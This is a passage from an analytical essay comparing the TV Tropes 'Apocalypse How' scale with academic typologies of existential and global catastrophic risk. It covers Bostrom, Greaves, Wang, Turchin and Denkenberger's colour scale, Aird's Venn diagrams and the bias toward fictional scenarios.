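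Torres's remedy was to give space and time separate axes, with intensity as a third. This helps in comparing Bostrom with TV Tropes because it separates out duration, which the classes leave out. The war followed by recovery and the collapse without recovery are both worldwide and survivable, and on Torres's axes they differ only in time. But time isn't sufficient either, because a permanent worldwide nuisance would match a permanent tyranny in both space and time. Somebody still has to judge which lasting harms are drastic enough to count as existential.

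Torres also objected that "terminal" was misleading, because it covered disasters that people survive, and that permanence appeared twice, in the definition of "terminal" and in "transgenerational". Bostrom's later word "crushing" resolves the first objection. The repetition remains but is arguably harmless, because permanence can refer to the rest of one person's life when describing severity and to all the generations that follow when describing scope.

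Greaves raised the more basic difficulty that researchers disagree on what an existential catastrophe is. She compared definitions based on extinction, actual loss of value, loss of expected value and loss of humanity's potential. Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Defining existential risk by extinction alone would bring Bostrom's typology much closer to the TV Tropes scale. The existential classes would begin at Class 3, and the unrecovered collapse and the tyranny would no longer count. The main exception would be a Class X in which settlers survive elsewhere. But Greaves rejected this definition as too narrow, because analysts worry about those other outcomes for much the same reasons as extinction. She also gave the example of climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction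 any closer. The world might look like a Class 1 at any one time, but the loss over the whole future could be immense.

The choice among the remaining definitions matters less for the six cases, since their descriptions already state what happens in the end. Greaves also suggested, without claiming to prove it, that the definitions based on expected value and on potential are equivalent under the best interpretation of "potential". Bostrom's definition, which is based on potential, may therefore differ less from the others than it appears to.

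The definition based on value actually lost is harder to use during a disaster. Greaves gave the example of a totalitarian takeover that seems highly likely to be permanent. While the regime might still fall, nobody can be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover can qualify immediately if it makes a good future much less likely. The same applies to the second and third cases in the table. Unlike a troper who has seen the end of a film, survivors of a ruined civilization could not know whether their descendants would rebuild it, but they could estimate the chances.

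## Use in online discussion of risk

The documented cases of people applying Apocalypse How to real disasters are on TV Tropes itself. A limited search of LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI), Hacker News and Reddit found nobody using the classes to discuss real dangers. The search did not separately cover the EA Forum, comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten or posts about AI from 2025 and 2026, so there may be scattered uses. The closest parallels are graded scales that several people have drawn up themselves.

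### Tropers on real disasters

The pages for Class 0 and Class 1 both end with a list headed "Real Life". The Class 0 list includes the collapse of several Bronze Age civilizations around 1200 BC, the Mongol invasions, the influenza of 1918, COVID-19, Hurricane Katrina and the Detroit riots of 1967. TV Tropes contributors put the influenza's death toll at 50 to 100 million, at least five times the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, while the riots damaged one city. Calling both events "Class 0" would obscure the distinction between global catastrophes and smaller disasters, which the term "global catastrophic risk" is meant to make.

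The entries are also unreliable in detail. According to the COVID-19 entry, even 1% of the world's population in 2020 would far exceed the deaths from the 1918 influenza, but 1% was about 78 million people, which is within the same page's range for influenza deaths. The Black Death is listed under Class 0 for killing about a third of Europe's population, and again on the TV Tropes page for Class 1 for killing an estimated 100 million people in Europe and China.

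The entry on climate change is more useful. A TV Tropes contributor puts it anywhere from Class 0 to "a Class 5 or 6", depending on how long people take to cut emissions, but considers anything above Class 1 or 2 unlikely. This is roughly how Cascio wanted his own classes to be used.

For Class 1, tropers consider possible events as well as past ones. They think a "limited" nuclear exchange between the superpowers would probably have been a high Class 1, at least early in the Cold War. A solar storm that destroyed most electronics would be a Class 1 if people could replace them, or a Class 2 if too many people lost access to food and water first. But even tropers, who maintain the scale, sometimes use a class number just to mean "very bad". They write that the Yellowstone volcano could cause "a Class 1 event for America", although TV Tropes defines Class 1 as planetary.

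### Other numbered scales

*Disruptions from small recessions to extinctions*, by Brian Wang, reprinted Cascio's classes for the Lifeboat Foundation and added levels for population loss. Level 1 is a loss of 90%, Level 2 is 99% and Level 3 is 99.9%. Each level leaves a tenth as many survivors as the one before, so the level equals log<sub>10</sub>(*N*/*S*), where *N* is the population before the disaster and *S* is the number of survivors.

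A fraction of a level therefore has a definite meaning, unlike the "1.5" that tropers use. The influenza in *The Stand*, which kills 99.44% of humanity, would be Level 2.25, and Thanos's killing of half of all life would be Level 0.3. Wang's Level 9 would have left six or seven people alive, which he thought too few for the species to continue. Extinction has no level, because the formula has no finite value when *S* is zero.

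Wang also estimated how often setbacks occur. He put recessions at once every five to fifteen years, depressions at once every 50 to 100 years, and dark ages, in which social order breaks down and the population falls, at about once every thousand years. These rough figures give a reader some idea of what to expect, which a class on Apocalypse How cannot. However, his levels count only deaths, so two disasters at the same level could leave very different chances of rebuilding.

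A forum user proposed another scale for conversations about existential risk. It has eight grades, which depend more on recovery than those of Apocalypse How. The table matches the two scales approximately, based on their definitions.

| Grade | What the world loses | Nearest class on Apocalypse How |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing permanent; even a war that kills 100 million people belongs here | 0 or 1 |
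| 1 | the world economy, and with it the ability to support as many people | 1 |
| 2 | long-distance travel and communication | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | much of human knowledge | 2 |
| 4 | the human species | 3 |
| 5 | all known life | 6 or X |
| 6 | Earth and all nearby space | around X-3 |
| 7 | the universe | X-4 |

The forum user defined an apocalypse as an event that permanently damages the world, so the step from Grade 0 to Grade 1 roughly separates recoverable catastrophes from existential ones. Apocalypse How has no equivalent step. The distinction is slightly blurred, however, because rebuilding after the loss of the economy at Grade 1 is "very difficult" rather than impossible. Grades 1 to 3 are also more informative than Apocalypse How's "disruption" and "collapse" because they are defined by what has stopped working.

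The author wanted words to distinguish ordinary disasters from the worst cases, and compared the result to the Kardashev scale, which ranks hypothetical civilizations by the energy they use. A commenter then suggested thirteen more kinds of apocalypse, including one where human values erode and others replace them, and one where people still behave normally but no longer have inner experience. The author found these interesting but had stopped at seven to keep the scale coarse and easy to remember. That seems sensible, but it leaves out outcomes that many people would consider as bad as extinction. These outcomes would also be hard to rank, because although losing all inner experience is presumably worse than losing the internet, whether it is worse than extinction is a philosophical question.

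Some people have wanted to replace the word "existential" with graded levels of risk. On the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:End civilization as we know it*, a contributor asked for "objectively definable levels of risk", arguing that at least some humans would almost inevitably survive any disaster. This objection is reasonable when "existential" is used loosely to mean that everyone dies, but it is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which already includes disasters with survivors.

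Even when levels can be defined, people who accept the same list may disagree about where a given disaster would end up. In the comments on *Levels of global catastrophes*, another graded list from LessWrong, readers disagreed about how far survivors would fall. One thought that after any survivable disaster people were unlikely to stay below seventeenth-century technology for more than a few years, since one or two people working full-time could build a useful early nineteenth-century machine shop in several years. Another replied that a lone surviving village might scavenge from a nearby city for decades and lose most of its educated people in the meantime, while on a remote island with nothing to scavenge, the obstacles would be raw materials, chemistry and too small an economy.

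### A colour for each danger

All these scales grade events by what happens, and only Wang's depends much on how often they happen. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger 2017, published in the journal *Futures* in 2018) proposes a colour code based mainly on probability. The code is modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids.

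Turchin and Denkenberger thought that probabilities, the usual way to express risk, worked badly for human extinction. Extinction happens at most once, so nobody can count how often it occurs, and there is little hard data about most of the possible causes other than asteroids. One survey had put the chance of human extinction in this century at 19%, a precision they considered meaningless. A probability of nuclear war also does not indicate whether the war would be a regional disaster or the end of the species. They wanted something simple that would help governments compare dangers, partly because the same budgets might have to cover all of them.

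They started with the extinction of *Homo sapiens* because they found "loss of potential" too hard to measure. They then estimated each danger's chance of causing it in the next 100 years, using bands whose upper limit is 100 times the lower limit. They argued that this was precise enough for making decisions, because an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth would require nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. Finally, they allowed for adjusting a colour to reflect severity and other factors.

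| Colour | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Red | artificial intelligence |
| Orange | nanotechnology; synthetic biology; full-scale nuclear war; a large global shortfall in agriculture |
| Yellow | natural pandemics; supervolcanic eruptions; global warming |
| Green | asteroids |

The remaining two colours, white and purple, are at the ends of the scale. Ranking risks by the size of their worst outcome would give a very different order. A large enough asteroid would be a Class 5 or higher on Apocalypse How, well above any natural pandemic, but it gets a lower colour because such impacts are so rare.

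Turchin and Denkenberger included smaller disasters by estimating how likely each was to lead to something worse. They gave any global catastrophe at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction, so one with a 50% chance of happening this century would add at least half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. They gave a collapse of civilization a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe.

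However, the figures are guesses, and the colours are sensitive to them. The paper quotes an estimate by Luke Oman, who studied nuclear winter, that a severe case would have a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. That is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the 1% minimum. The paper also allows for chains of later misfortunes, which may explain some of the gap, but a difference that large is enough to move a danger by at least one colour.

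### Kinds of catastrophe that overlap

Other writers on risk have sorted catastrophes by kind without ranking them. Michael Aird wrote the post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* in response to people who used these terms as synonyms or assumed that one kind of catastrophe was always a subset of another. In his diagrams, human extinction is both a global and an existential catastrophe, but each of those two categories also includes cases that the other does not.

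The less obvious cases are existential catastrophes that are not global catastrophes. Aird borrows Toby Ord's idea of a "desired dystopia", a permanently bad world that most of its inhabitants want. For example, people might deliberately replace themselves with machines, not realising that the machines cannot feel. If this happened gradually, there might be no sudden rise in deaths and no economic damage, and perhaps nobody living through it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

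A catastrophe of suffering need not be existential either. If a quarter of the universe were filled with suffering and the rest with happiness, people would disagree about whether humanity had fulfilled its potential or failed terribly. Aird acknowledges that the boundaries in his diagrams therefore depend on ethics. A commenter objected that the older definition of an s-risk, as more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, could include a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, now compares the suffering with the amount expected in the future.

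Overlapping categories are hard to rank on a single scale. If a desired dystopia is existential but not global, and a recoverable plague is global but not existential, neither category contains the other, and someone has to decide which ranks higher. A diagram can show both without ranking them, which is an advantage when people disagree about the order.

Discussion of AI has a similar problem with "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to disaster. *Varieties of doom*, a LessWrong post, criticises the term for combining outcomes that are morally very different. It divides doom into seven layers, some less bad than death and others worse. The outermost is "existential ennui", in which machines satisfy every human desire, including the desire for company, better than other people can. This could happen without anyone dying, and society might look prosperous.

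Two people who both give a p(doom) of 12% might therefore agree on very little, if one means extinction and the other means loneliness. The first could make their meaning clear by saying "Class 3", but the second could not, because Apocalypse How has no class for a world that works well but makes human beings feel useless. *Varieties of doom* also argues that the layers are entangled, so sorting them does not make their probabilities independent.

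### Borrowing from fiction

A scale like Apocalypse How is short and ordered, and its examples are more memorable than a table of probabilities. It also has a separate step for human extinction, whereas Jeff Kaufman complained in *All vs Most* (2012) that stories tend not to distinguish between a threat to everyone and a threat to most people. He thought writers like huge numbers of deaths because everything else seems unimportant in comparison, which explains why a hero would drop everything to stop an evil scientist. A threat to kill 90% of people serves that purpose as well as a threat to kill everyone. Kaufman considered the difference enormous because, like Parfit, he counted the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

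TV Tropes contributors do not always separate damage to society from human extinction, even though the scale allows it. In the film *Children of Men*, universal infertility is slowly driving humanity extinct. TV Tropes lists it under Class 1, adding only that Class 3 "is not entirely ruled out". The contributor graded the state of society during the film and treated extinction, the film's subject, as a possible complication.

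Fiction can also distort people's sense of what is likely, which Bostrom called the "good-story bias" in his 2002 paper. People who get their ideas about the future largely from films and novels will probably overestimate dangers that make a good story. Films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning and nobody to take its place, because that would be dull to watch. But Bostrom thought such an extinction might be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes repel, and he suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities.

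The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2007 essay about generalising from fictional evidence. A novelist has to choose one outcome and describe it as fact, whereas a forecaster should spread probability over many. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. *The Matrix* can become people's starting point when they bring it up in a discussion of AI, even if they don't believe it is a prediction.

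The bias can also work in the other direction. When the forum Tildes discussed Timothy B. Lee's article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, one reader admitted expecting, from the headline, another claim that something in a film could never happen in real life. The article was more careful than that, and examined how particular storytelling conventions apply to machine learning. But the reader's first reaction suggests that citing a wiki about fiction could make a serious warning easier to dismiss.

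These objections apply more to the examples than to the definitions. The term "planetary species extinction" implies nothing about heroes or probability, and a person could use the classes without mentioning a film. But the examples make the scale memorable, and without them it loses much of its appeal.

The same number can mean different things on different scales. Human extinction is Class 3 on Apocalypse How and Grade 4 on the forum user's scale, while Class 4 on Apocalypse How means the loss of most higher life. In a third scale, another forum user's ranking of robot uprisings, Level 7 is named after the *Matrix* films and means that machines defeat and probably enslave humanity without wiping it out. Anyone who has seen the films can at least guess what such a label means. Anissimov dropped Cascio's class numbers from his final list and used names such as "neoviruses" and "Drexlerian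 nanoweapons". Readers may have to look those up too, but "human extinction" is short and almost everyone understands it.
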